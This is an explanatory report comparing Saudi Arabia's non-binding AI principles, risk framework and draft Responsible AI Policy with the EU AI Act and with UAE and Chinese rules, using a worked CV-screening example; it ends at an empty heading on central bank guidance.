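# Saudi Arabia's soft-law approach to AI compared with the EU AI Act

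## What AI rules has SDAIA issued, and are any of them binding?

Saudi Arabia has no statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Instead, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the government body that leads and regulates data and AI in the Kingdom, has published principles, guidelines and frameworks for building and using AI responsibly. These are soft law, meaning they set expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own. The European Union chose hard law, which consists of binding rules that an authority or a court can enforce with penalties. It adopted the EU AI Act, a regulation whose duties depend on a system's risk and on whether a model is general-purpose.

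All the AI-specific rules SDAIA has put into effect are non-binding soft law. However, the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), a binding statute that SDAIA enforces, applies to AI systems that process personal data. In April 2026 SDAIA proposed a Responsible AI Policy with mandatory duties, but it is still a draft. According to the law firm CMS's country guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the government has announced no formal process for enacting an AI law.

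### SDAIA's mandate and the rank of its documents

King Salman created SDAIA by royal order in 2019. Its regulatory powers come from Resolution No. 292 of the Council of Ministers, the Saudi cabinet, issued in December of that year. Article 4, which SDAIA recites at the start of its AI Ethics Principles (*مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2023), gives it the job of regulating the data and AI sectors. SDAIA must write policies, standards and controls, circulate them to government and non-government bodies, and follow up on compliance, all in accordance with the relevant statutory provisions.

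A statute (*nizam*) ranks higher than anything SDAIA can issue on its own. The cabinet approves it, normally after debate in the Shura Council, an appointed consultative assembly, and the king then issues it by royal decree. The Basic Law of Governance, which functions as a constitution, requires that decree and allows no punishment without a basis in sharia or statute. SDAIA can write "must" in a guideline, and its mandate to follow up compliance gives the word some force, especially inside government, but a fine on a private company must be based on a statute.

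In July 2026, another Saudi regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published *الدليل التوعوي لتبني الذكاء الاصطناعي لدى الشركات التقنية*, a guide to AI adoption for technology companies. CST describes the guide as advisory and non-binding, and reminds companies that they remain responsible for complying with the statutes and regulations that apply to them.

Official accounts tend not to separate binding rules from non-binding ones. Abdulrahman Al-Habib, a senior SDAIA adviser, counted more than 12 AI governance tools in September 2026, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). SDAIA's overview of its "regulatory tools", in Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Builds Regulatory Environment for Data, AI to Promote Responsible Use*, lists the PDPL alongside its governance policies. A count of tools therefore doesn't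 show how many rules a company could be penalized for breaking.

### The AI Ethics Principles of 2023

The 2023 text of the AI Ethics Principles is version 1, though some accounts call it version 2. The title page of the Arabic original reads "first edition, September 2023". Those accounts may be counting an earlier document as the first version. SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, said in September 2026 that work on the principles began in 2021 and that Saudi Arabia issued a document of ethics principles in 2022, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026).

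SDAIA addresses the principles to all individuals and public, private and non-profit bodies that develop or adopt AI-based solutions. The seven principles are integrity and fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefits, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, and accountability and responsibility. SDAIA uses most of the document to explain how they apply at four stages in a system's life: planning and design, data preparation, building and performance measurement, and deployment and monitoring.

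For fairness, for example, developers choose a metric at the design stage and set the threshold at which a result counts as unfair. They then keep sensitive data out of the model's inputs or justify including it. They test the model against the threshold while building it, and after launch they monitor whether its results drift past that threshold. SDAIA writes more directly under reliability and safety, where it calls for human oversight of any system whose decisions are irreversible or concern the preservation of life, and states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

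The document also sorts AI systems into four risk tiers:

- Minimal or no risk, such as spam filters. SDAIA imposes no restrictions but recommends that these systems follow the principles.
- Limited risk, with software related to jobs, development and performance as the example. The principles apply.
- High risk to basic human rights. These systems must undergo conformity assessments, and their operators must observe the relevant statutory requirements as well as the principles.
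- Unacceptable risk to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. SDAIA does not allow these systems, and its examples are social scoring, the exploitation of children, and the distortion of behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

The rules for the upper two tiers read like hard law, but the compliance chapter provides only for optional registration and motivational badges, with no fines. SDAIA can measure how far a registered organisation follows the principles and help it review its reports, which are also optional. SDAIA may then award a badge that reflects how mature the organisation's practices are. The text names no outside body to carry out the conformity assessments on high-risk systems and no consequence for skipping them.

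SDAIA relies mainly on organisations to assess themselves using a checklist of yes-or-no questions, with 28 for the planning and design stage alone. The checklist asks whether the team has set up a procedure for stopping the system when it goes wrong, and whether it has estimated the harm the system could do to users or third parties. SDAIA also provides templates and tools, including a public fairness report, an ethical impact assessment, and links to free software for detecting bias. Inside each organisation, the head or the data officer approves an ethics plan and an annual report, a compliance officer and an AI officer run the programme, and an assessor audits the systems.

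The law firm Morrison Foerster calls SDAIA a "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority" under the principles. The Arabic text supports "regulatory" and "supervisory" better than "enforcement". SDAIA's tasks are to update the principles, plan their adoption, advise organisations, measure compliance through the optional register, and coordinate with sector regulators. Coordination comes closest to enforcement, because a sector regulator may have binding powers that SDAIA lacks.

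### Guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes

The principles date from the first year of mass interest in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) but barely cover it. SDAIA addressed it in separate guidelines (Arab News, *Saudi data chiefs issue new guidelines on safe use of generative AI*). A version for the general public, SDAIA's *مبادئ الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي للعموم* (2025), covers definitions, benefits, principles of use, and risks with ways to reduce them. SDAIA says the document is meant to encourage investment in the technology as well as responsible use of it, so it is partly promotional. CMS classes the generative AI guideline as non-binding.

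A deepfake is synthetic audio, video or imagery that imitates a real person. According to Morrison Foerster, SDAIA's guidance on deepfakes covers misinformation, misuse of identity and privacy violations, and recommends measures for developers and users of the technology. Because these measures are only recommendations, someone who makes a harmful deepfake is liable only if they break a statute, such as the PDPL if they misuse personal data. Morrison Foerster also lists two other advisory texts, a framework to help organisations prepare for adopting AI and a guide to more than 100 types of bias.

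### The National AI Risk Management Framework

The 2023 checklist helps an organisation find out whether it has thought about risk, but gives no way to measure one risk against another. SDAIA filled that gap with the National AI Risk Management Framework, a method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring AI risks in government and private entities. An earlier draft had gone out for comment on Istitlaa, the government's online consultation platform, as the US International Trade Administration told American companies at the time. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) dates the launch of the finished framework to 14 July 2026. Gowling WLG, a law firm whose summary is the fullest in English, puts publication in April, but July is the safer date because the news reports were published at the time of the launch.

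Gowling WLG describes the method as having five phases. The official announcement, in Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*, lists four because it combines identification and assessment, but the content is the same.

An organisation first describes the system's purpose, its permitted and forbidden uses, its inputs and outputs, how much it does without human involvement, and which changes should trigger a new assessment. It then lists the risks under seven headings, which cover bias, privacy, misinformation, deliberate misuse, over-reliance by users, effects on jobs and the environment, and unreliability. For each risk, it records whether the system or a person causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk would appear before or after launch.

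Next comes the scoring. The organisation rates the likelihood of each risk from 1 to 4 and its impact from 1 to 4, and multiplies the two:

| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
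| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

The impact rating depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it reaches, how sensitive the data or decisions are, and how fast someone can repair the damage. SDAIA reserves "catastrophic" for threats to public safety, loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data.

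In the fourth phase, the organisation chooses among four treatments. It can avoid the risk by redesigning, restricting or stopping the system, or mitigate it with technical or organisational safeguards. It can transfer part of the risk through insurance or contracts, though it keeps its own governance duties. It can also accept the risk if it is within agreed limits and the organisation plans to review it. Each safeguard gets an owner, a deadline and a measure of success. The organisation then scores the remaining risk and formally decides whether to approve the system, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it. In the last phase, the organisation monitors the system, using warning levels for error rates and data drift, and starts the process again whenever something important changes.

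SDAIA's worked example is a government agency whose staff use a large language model to draft memos and reports, with a person reviewing every output. As an illustration, suppose such an agency sees a 30% chance that a wrong figure will slip into an official memo within a year, with medium impact. Multiplying a likelihood score of 3 by an impact score of 2 gives 6, a medium risk. To reduce it, the agency has staff check every figure against its source. If the chance falls to 5%, the score becomes 2 × 2 = 4. That is still a medium risk, so the agency records it, names an owner and continues using the model. Gowling WLG reports that all eight risks in SDAIA's example are rated medium.

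The arithmetic is convenient but produces some awkward results. A 60% probability is 120 times as high as a 0.5% probability but gets only four times the score. A rare threat to public safety therefore scores 4, the same as a near-certain nuisance. A catastrophic harm with a 40% chance of happening within the year is rated only "high". SDAIA also defines AI risk as a combination of likelihood, severity and uncertainty about how the model will behave, but the formula includes only the first two. An organisation that cares about rare disasters will have to allow for these limitations when setting its acceptance limits, because the chart's colours don't reflect them.

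The Saudi news site Akhbaar24 calls the framework an advisory reference in *"سدايا" تطلق الإطار الوطني لإدارة مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Gowling WLG likewise describes it as a flexible guide that sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. SDAIA wrote the framework for all government and private organisations, but none of them faces a penalty under it.

### The draft Global AI Hub Law

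CST, not SDAIA, released the draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation on 14 April 2025. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that it would create three types of hub, including "data embassies", which are data centres on Saudi soil that host a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's law. Despite its name, the draft concerns whose law governs hosted data and puts no duties on AI systems as such. CMS notes that the government has not enacted it.

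### The draft Responsible AI Policy

SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy could change the current rules. SDAIA posted the draft on Istitlaa and invited the public, companies and government bodies to comment. Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Invites Public, Entities to Share Views on Responsible AI Policy Draft* reproduces the announcement. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, and Access Partnership, a consultancy, have summarised the draft in English. The draft covers government, business, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in Saudi Arabia, the same broad audience as in 2023.

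The draft again has four tiers, but this time it sets enforceable rules for the upper two. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026), it would ban the release of critical-risk systems, and of high-risk systems until SDAIA has received and accredited their safety reports and technical test results. SDAIA could order the suspension of systems in either tier and take "deterrent measures" against noncompliant providers, though the summary does not specify a fine. The lower tiers are limited and low risk (Digital Policy Alert calls the latter "minimal or negligible"), and the published summaries list no special duties for them. SDAIA would also publish a register classifying AI systems by risk level, which would help companies tell which tier their systems fall into.

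Operators of high-risk systems would send SDAIA periodic safety reports after release, covering performance, incidents and repairs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) lists audit and assurance obligations for the same tier.

Other duties do not depend on the tier, at least in the summaries:

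- Private entities that develop, operate or deploy AI products and services would apply to SDAIA for registration and receive a certificate, which they would renew every year, Digital Policy Alert reports. Access Partnership describes the duty a little differently, as registration of certain AI systems.
- Developers would embed tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI outputs so that people can trace them. They would also add content tracking, diversify their data sources to reduce bias, and build in features that explain outputs to users, in Digital Policy Alert's account of the design rules.
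- Developers, operators and users alike would have to ensure that systems work without bias or discrimination, and entities would check this periodically, according to Digital Policy Alert.
- Each entity would set up an AI office that reports to SDAIA, and appoint a system evaluator and at least one "protection representative" to apply safety guardrails. Digital Policy Alert also lists staff training, lifecycle documentation and protections for children.
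- Government entities would notify SDAIA immediately of serious incidents and shut systems down as far as necessary to limit the harm, Digital Policy Alert reports.

As summarised, the watermark duty looks the hardest to meet because "all outputs" includes text. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark from text far more easily than cropping can remove a good one from an image.

The draft adds two softer measures to these duties. Ethics labels would show how mature an organisation's compliance is, much like the 2023 badges. A regulatory sandbox would support testing and certification by letting companies try out systems in a controlled setting under SDAIA's supervision. The clearest change from 2023 is in registration, which was then an optional way to earn a badge and would become mandatory under the draft. Mandatory compliance would start with large companies and with entities in high-risk sectors.

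The consultation opened on 3 April 2026 and closed on 3 May. Digital Policy Alert and Access Partnership both give that closing date. Some accounts give June, possibly through confusion with another SDAIA draft, the "AI First" policy on AI adoption in public bodies. Akhbaar24's *توجيه الجهات الحكومية باعتماد سياسة "الذكاء الاصطناعي أولاً"* covered that draft in late June, when it was open for comment.

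No final version of the Responsible AI Policy is on record, and Digital Policy Alert still lists the consultation as in processing. The OECD's database of national AI policies has an entry, *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), which an OECD analyst added on 8 September 2026. It gives the policy's status as "Proposed or under development", yet it also labels the policy "Binding" and reports early outcomes, such as greater awareness of governance practices. A text that SDAIA has not adopted cannot bind anyone yet, so the label makes sense only as a description of what the policy is meant to become. According to the entry, the policy is expected to become more enforceable through supporting regulations, standards and compliance mechanisms, all of which SDAIA or the cabinet would still have to write.

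## How do the Saudi rules differ from the EU AI Act?

The main difference is that a company can be fined for breaching the EU AI Act, by up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, but not for ignoring SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles or its risk framework. In practice the gap is narrower for now, because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy would bring the Saudi rules closer to the EU's, and on a few points it goes further.

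### How the EU AI Act works

The Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers, whose definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. When an employer buys software that ranks CVs, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The Act has four main sets of rules, and several can apply to the same product.

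The first set bans certain practices. The original eight include harmful manipulation, social scoring, and reading people's emotions from their faces or voices at work or school. In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without their consent. The new bans cover systems built to produce such material, and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards.

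The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check their training data for bias, write technical documentation and design for human oversight. Before release, they must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements.

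The EU AI Act's transparency duties apply to chatbots and generated content, whatever their risk level. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them.

The last set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. Their providers must document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents.

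National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since July 2026, the AI Office has also been the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The office can inspect premises, copy records, and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

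Fines for banned practices under the EU AI Act go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. For most other breaches the ceiling is €15 million or 3%, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the same ceiling for providers of general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million for a banned practice and €60 million for most other breaches. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts.

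### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. The dates below come from the regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original eight bans | In application since 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | In application since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
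| Transparency | In application since 2 August 2026; providers of older content generators had until 2 December to start marking outputs |
| Two new bans | In application since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

Some high-risk systems may escape the duties even after those dates. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. The effect will depend on how regulators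 treat the frequent updates that AI products receive.

### The two regimes point by point

| | EU AI Act | Saudi instruments already issued | Draft Responsible AI Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding regulation | Non-binding AI principles, guidelines and frameworks, with the binding PDPL for personal data | Proposal with mandatory duties, not in force |
| Who it covers | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors, including some outside the EU; exempts purely military and national security uses | All bodies and individuals that develop or adopt AI, under the Ethics Principles | Government, business, non-profits and individuals that develop, use or publish AI in the Kingdom |
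| Risk classification | Lists of practices, uses and products | Four broad tiers, plus a separate score for each risk | Four tiers, with a public register of classified systems |
| Bans | Ten practices | "Unacceptable" systems, with no penalty attached | Release of critical-risk systems |
| Checks before release | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, often by the provider itself | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, with no named assessor | SDAIA accreditation of safety reports and test results for high-risk systems |
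| General-purpose models | Dedicated duties, with more for the most capable models | Advice on generative AI only | No dedicated tier reported, but watermarks on all AI outputs |
| Remedies for people harmed | Complaints and some explanations; compensation comes from other laws | Other statutes only | No individual remedy reported |
| Penalties | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | None under the AI instruments; the PDPL has its own | Suspension and unspecified "deterrent measures" |

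The Saudi draft is stricter than the EU AI Act on checks before release. According to the Act's recitals, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that involve an outside assessor, so providers of hiring or credit-scoring tools assess their own products. The Saudi draft would give that check to SDAIA. It would also require registration regardless of risk tier, while the EU's register mainly covers systems in the Annex III areas. On watermarks, the EU requires marking only as far as is technically feasible, and the published summaries of the Saudi draft do not include this qualification.

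The EU AI Act gives individuals limited rights. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation, but the Act creates no right to compensation. Agent Liability's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* notes that a separate EU directive on product liability makes software a product subject to strict liability. Member states must write that directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would do little for someone unfairly rejected for a job by an algorithm.

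In Saudi Arabia, a person harmed by AI has to find a statute that covers the harm. The law firm HSF Kramer points to the PDPL and to the Anti-Cybercrime Law, which prohibits using information technology to harm others and probably covers harm done with AI. The firm also notes that Saudi Arabia has no published case law on AI, so the outcome of such a claim is hard to predict.

### Do the Saudi tiers mirror the EU ones?

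Agent Liability's *Saudi Arabia AI regulation operators guide 2026* makes the common claim that SDAIA's four tiers "map closely" to the EU's, so companies that already comply with the EU Act have only a modest gap to close. The labels do match. The Commission often explains its Act using four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), and SDAIA used almost the same words in 2023. Both put social scoring, the exploitation of children and harmful manipulation in the top tier.

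The legal consequences differ at every level where the EU imposes duties. Selling a banned system in the EU can bring a fine of 7% of turnover, while SDAIA's principles set no penalty for an "unacceptable" one. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, a provider that skips a conformity assessment will risk a fine there. In Saudi Arabia, it would at most lose the chance to earn a badge. For limited-risk systems, SDAIA asks for more on paper, because all seven of its principles apply, whereas the EU mostly requires disclosure.

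The same product can also fall into different tiers under the two systems. Hiring software is high-risk in the EU because Annex III lists it. SDAIA's example of limited risk is software related to jobs, development and performance, which seems to include hiring tools. But the Arabic word for "jobs" (*وظائف*) also means "functions", so the example may not be about employment, and a tool that shuts people out of work could count as a high risk to basic rights. An employer in Riyadh could defend classifying its hiring software as either limited or high risk, and would face no penalty under the principles for either choice.

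Some of the draft's duties would apply to every risk tier, but the strictest ones, the ban and the pre-release check, depend on classification. AI in Arabia's *Saudi Arabia's Draft Responsible AI Policy Closes Consultation on 3 May* (2026) is therefore only partly right that the draft regulates through universal design principles instead of risk categories. If SDAIA adopts the draft in this form, the Saudi tiers will resemble the EU's more closely in legal effect than they do now.

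A company could complete much of SDAIA's self-assessment checklist with the documentation and bias tests that the EU requires, but an SDAIA badge doesn't count as a conformity assessment in the EU.

### An employer screening job applicants in Riyadh and Paris

Suppose a retailer has 200 applicants for a job and buys a tool that ranks their CVs. A recruiter invites the top 20 to interview. The vendor trained the tool on past hires, most of them men, and it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. EU legislators warned in recital 57 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, that recruitment systems "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination".

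In Riyadh, the vendor should test the tool for fairness under SDAIA's principles, and the retailer can score the risk of bias with the national framework. Both steps are voluntary, and no regulator has to approve the tool. But the PDPL binds the retailer because CVs contain personal data. HSF Kramer reads the law as covering automated decisions that use such data.

A woman rejected after the tool ranked her lower has no claim under the AI principles. She would have to rely on Saudi labour law, which prohibits discrimination in hiring on grounds including sex, age and disability, or on the PDPL if the retailer mishandled her data. She could struggle to prove her case, since no binding AI rule requires the retailer to keep the tool's logs or explain its ranking.

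The draft policy would change this if SDAIA classed hiring tools as high-risk, which is not settled. The vendor would then need SDAIA's accreditation before release, the retailer would have to check periodically for bias, and SDAIA could suspend the tool.

In December 2026, the legal position in Paris is closer to Riyadh's than the comparison of the two regimes suggests. The EU has postponed the duties for some high-risk AI systems, including those used in employment, to December 2027, according to National Law Review, so no authority can yet fine the retailer for lacking a high-risk compliance file. Two older laws protect the applicant in the meantime. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions, though it may not help if the recruiter genuinely reviews each application. French labour law bans discrimination in recruitment, and once an applicant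 presents facts that suggest it, the employer has to justify the decision. The AI Act's ban on using AI to read candidates' emotions from their faces also applies already, and the retailer would face the 7% fine if it did this in video interviews.

From 2 December 2027, a vendor launching a new tool will have to examine its data for bias, write the technical documentation, assess the tool's conformity itself and register it in the EU database. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the retailer's duties:

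- Follow the vendor's instructions and put a competent person with real authority in charge of oversight.
- Make sure the input data is relevant and representative, where the retailer controls it.
- Keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Tell applicants that it is using the system. If current employees are also subject to it, the retailer must inform them and their representatives before use.

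A private retailer would not normally need to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which is mainly for public bodies.

If the retailer then has reason to believe that normal use of the tool poses a risk to fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority. A malfunction that leads to unlawful discrimination also counts as a serious incident, which the retailer must report immediately. The authority can order corrections, take the tool off the market and impose fines. A body that protects equality rights can request the relevant documents through that authority. The applicant can complain too, and can ask the retailer to explain the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, as the Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations* describes. She would still go to a labour court for compensation.

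The starting date of the right to an explanation is less clear. Agent Liability's *EU AI Act Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change Article 86. But the Omnibus postponed the rule that classifies hiring tools as high-risk, and the right depends on that classification. A job applicant probably can't rely on the right before December 2027.

The retailer would take on more work if it replaced the specialist tool with a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs. Because this would give the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the retailer could itself become the provider and owe the full set of provider duties. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the chatbot's original provider would have to supply documentation and technical access unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

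### When the Act reaches a Saudi company

The EU AI Act can apply to companies with no office in the EU. Its scope rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, cover any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. They also cover providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

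A Riyadh software company that sells its CV-ranking tool to a French retailer is a provider under the Act. The Act still covers the company if it keeps the software in Riyadh and sends the retailer only a ranked list, because the retailer uses the output in France. The Act does not cover a Saudi employer filling a job in Riyadh merely because a French citizen applies, since the employer uses the ranking in Saudi Arabia.

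It is harder to tell whether the Act applies when output reaches the EU without the company intending it, for example when a Saudi client forwards a report to its Paris branch. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) points out that a recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that the output is used there. The article is binding and the recital only helps to interpret it, so a cautious company would state in its contracts where clients may use the output.

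The Act will also require a Saudi provider of a high-risk system to appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate. Providers of general-purpose models already have this duty, except for some that release open-source models. It could apply to HUMAIN, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025, if it offered such a model in the EU. EU authorities may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU, but they can still order its product off the market.

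### Is the EU model too rigid or too costly?

Legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

Some of the best evidence against the EU's approach comes from the EU itself. In the recitals to the Omnibus, it concedes that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". The technical standards that tell providers in detail how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. The EU also softened the duty on AI literacy, partly because it weighed on small firms. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it.

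Changing a statute is also slow. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it took effect only six days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Until then, companies had to prepare for duties that might not apply. SDAIA, by contrast, can revise a guideline without going through a legislature.

Defenders of the Act can reply that the EU kept the Act's duties and attributed their delay to missing standards and authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal guide to the amendments, calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary because the EU also added two bans. The amendments also reduce costs in narrower ways, by simplifying documentation for smaller companies and providing a way to remove overlaps with product safety law. This reply is a good answer to the charge that binding rules cannot adapt, but a weaker one on cost, because companies with simpler forms must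 still do the testing and record-keeping.

Some Saudi scholarship leaves room for binding AI rules, provided the authorities can adjust them. In *An analytical framework for an ethics of AI in Saudi Arabia*, Abulaban and Belabes (2025), of King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah, compare SDAIA's principles with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics rather than with the EU Act. They acknowledge that it is difficult to turn principles into concrete measures, and call for "adequate regulations that should not be rigid".

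Cost is therefore a stronger argument against the EU's timetable and paperwork than against binding rules in general. In the hiring example, the retailer could keep logs and tell applicants about the tool for much less than a full conformity file would cost, and these steps would give a rejected applicant much of what she needs to bring a claim. A regulator could make both duties binding without copying the rest of the Act.

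## How does the Saudi approach compare with those of the UAE and China?

The UAE's approach is close to Saudi Arabia's. The UAE has a national strategy, a charter of AI principles and a data protection law, but no AI statute. China has no general AI statute either, yet many of its AI rules are binding. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must normally submit it for review by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and must label the content the chatbot produces.

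### The UAE's federal rules

The UAE has no standalone federal law regulating the development or use of AI, according to the law firm Al Tamimi's briefing *UAE Establishes New Federal Authority for AI and Data*. CMS's tracker *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* lists none as forthcoming. On 1 October 2026, Nidal Al Tunaiji's *Al Bayan* column *الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل* still described AI legislation as an opportunity ahead of the country.

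The UAE relies mostly on policy instead. The government launched its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 in 2017 and updated it in 2023. A later charter sets out 12 principles, including fairness, privacy, reliability and human control, according to Chambers' *Building the World's First AI-Native Government*. Chambers dates the charter to 2025, but CMS dates it to June 2024. Dubai also awards an "AI Seal" to AI suppliers it has verified. The seal is a little like SDAIA's badges, but its purpose is to help buyers find credible vendors.

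A 2018 UAE decree-law lets the cabinet license AI projects that no existing rules cover, but it sets no general requirements for AI systems. Someone harmed by AI would turn to the cybercrime law, the penal code, the civil code or data protection law, much as in Saudi Arabia.

The two countries differ most in data protection. The UAE's statute has been in force since January 2022, but as of June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), the government had not issued the regulations needed to apply it or clearly named a supervisor for private companies. SDAIA has been able to fully enforce Saudi Arabia's PDPL since September 2024. Both countries have hard law on personal data, but a company in mainland Dubai has had much less reason to fear enforcement than one in Riyadh.

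The UAE may be about to close that gap. On 14 June 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. It combines the federal AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and a data office that, as Morgan Lewis notes, never became fully operational. *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026) reports that the authority answers to the cabinet and that its tasks include developing AI legislation. Al Tamimi cautions that its power to make and enforce rules or supervise companies depends on a formal mandate whose scope is still unclear.

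Two months later, a parliamentary committee found that the UAE had no clear national framework for using AI in official statistics. It recommended a unified framework for digital governance, as the newspaper Emarat Al Youm reports in *لحماية البيانات.. لجنة برلمانية توصي بإطار وطني موحد للحوكمة الرقمية* (2026).

### Binding rules inside a financial free zone

The UAE has one binding rule written for AI, but it applies only in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC). The DIFC and the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) are financial free zones with their own civil and commercial laws, courts and regulators. Each has a data protection commissioner who issues decisions and imposes sanctions, according to Morgan Lewis.

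In September 2023, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) added Regulation 10, which covers systems that process personal data with some autonomy, to its data protection rules. According to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026), the regulation treats the "deployer" as the controller of the data. The deployer is anyone under whose authority or for whose benefit the system runs, while an "operator" runs the system on the deployer's direction.

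Both must tell users that the system processes their data without direct human control, what it does with the output, and which safeguards it has. They must also keep a register of uses and be able to show that the system calls in a human when its processing may discriminate unfairly.

Regulation 10 prohibits high-risk processing except under certain conditions. According to Mayer Brown, these are that the commissioner has established certification requirements, the system works only for purposes that humans defined or approved, "or" the company has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer. Read literally, that "or" would let a company satisfy the rule just by appointing an officer, which would be an odd result for a prohibition. A company would be wise to plan on meeting all three conditions.

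Full enforcement began in January 2026, according to the compliance software company Vanta. The certification scheme was still being developed in mid-2026. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* (2026) explains that the DIFC consulted until 18 July on amendments that would add safety to the design principles and let the commissioner recognise outside certificates.

Suppose the retailer from the hiring example opened two offices in Dubai, one in the DIFC and one on the mainland. Regulation 10 would cover the DIFC office's CV-ranking tool if the tool works with some autonomy, and according to Vanta, automated hiring decisions may bring certification and governance duties. The mainland office would need to consider only the unfinished federal data law and ordinary employment law.

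### Guidance from the central bank

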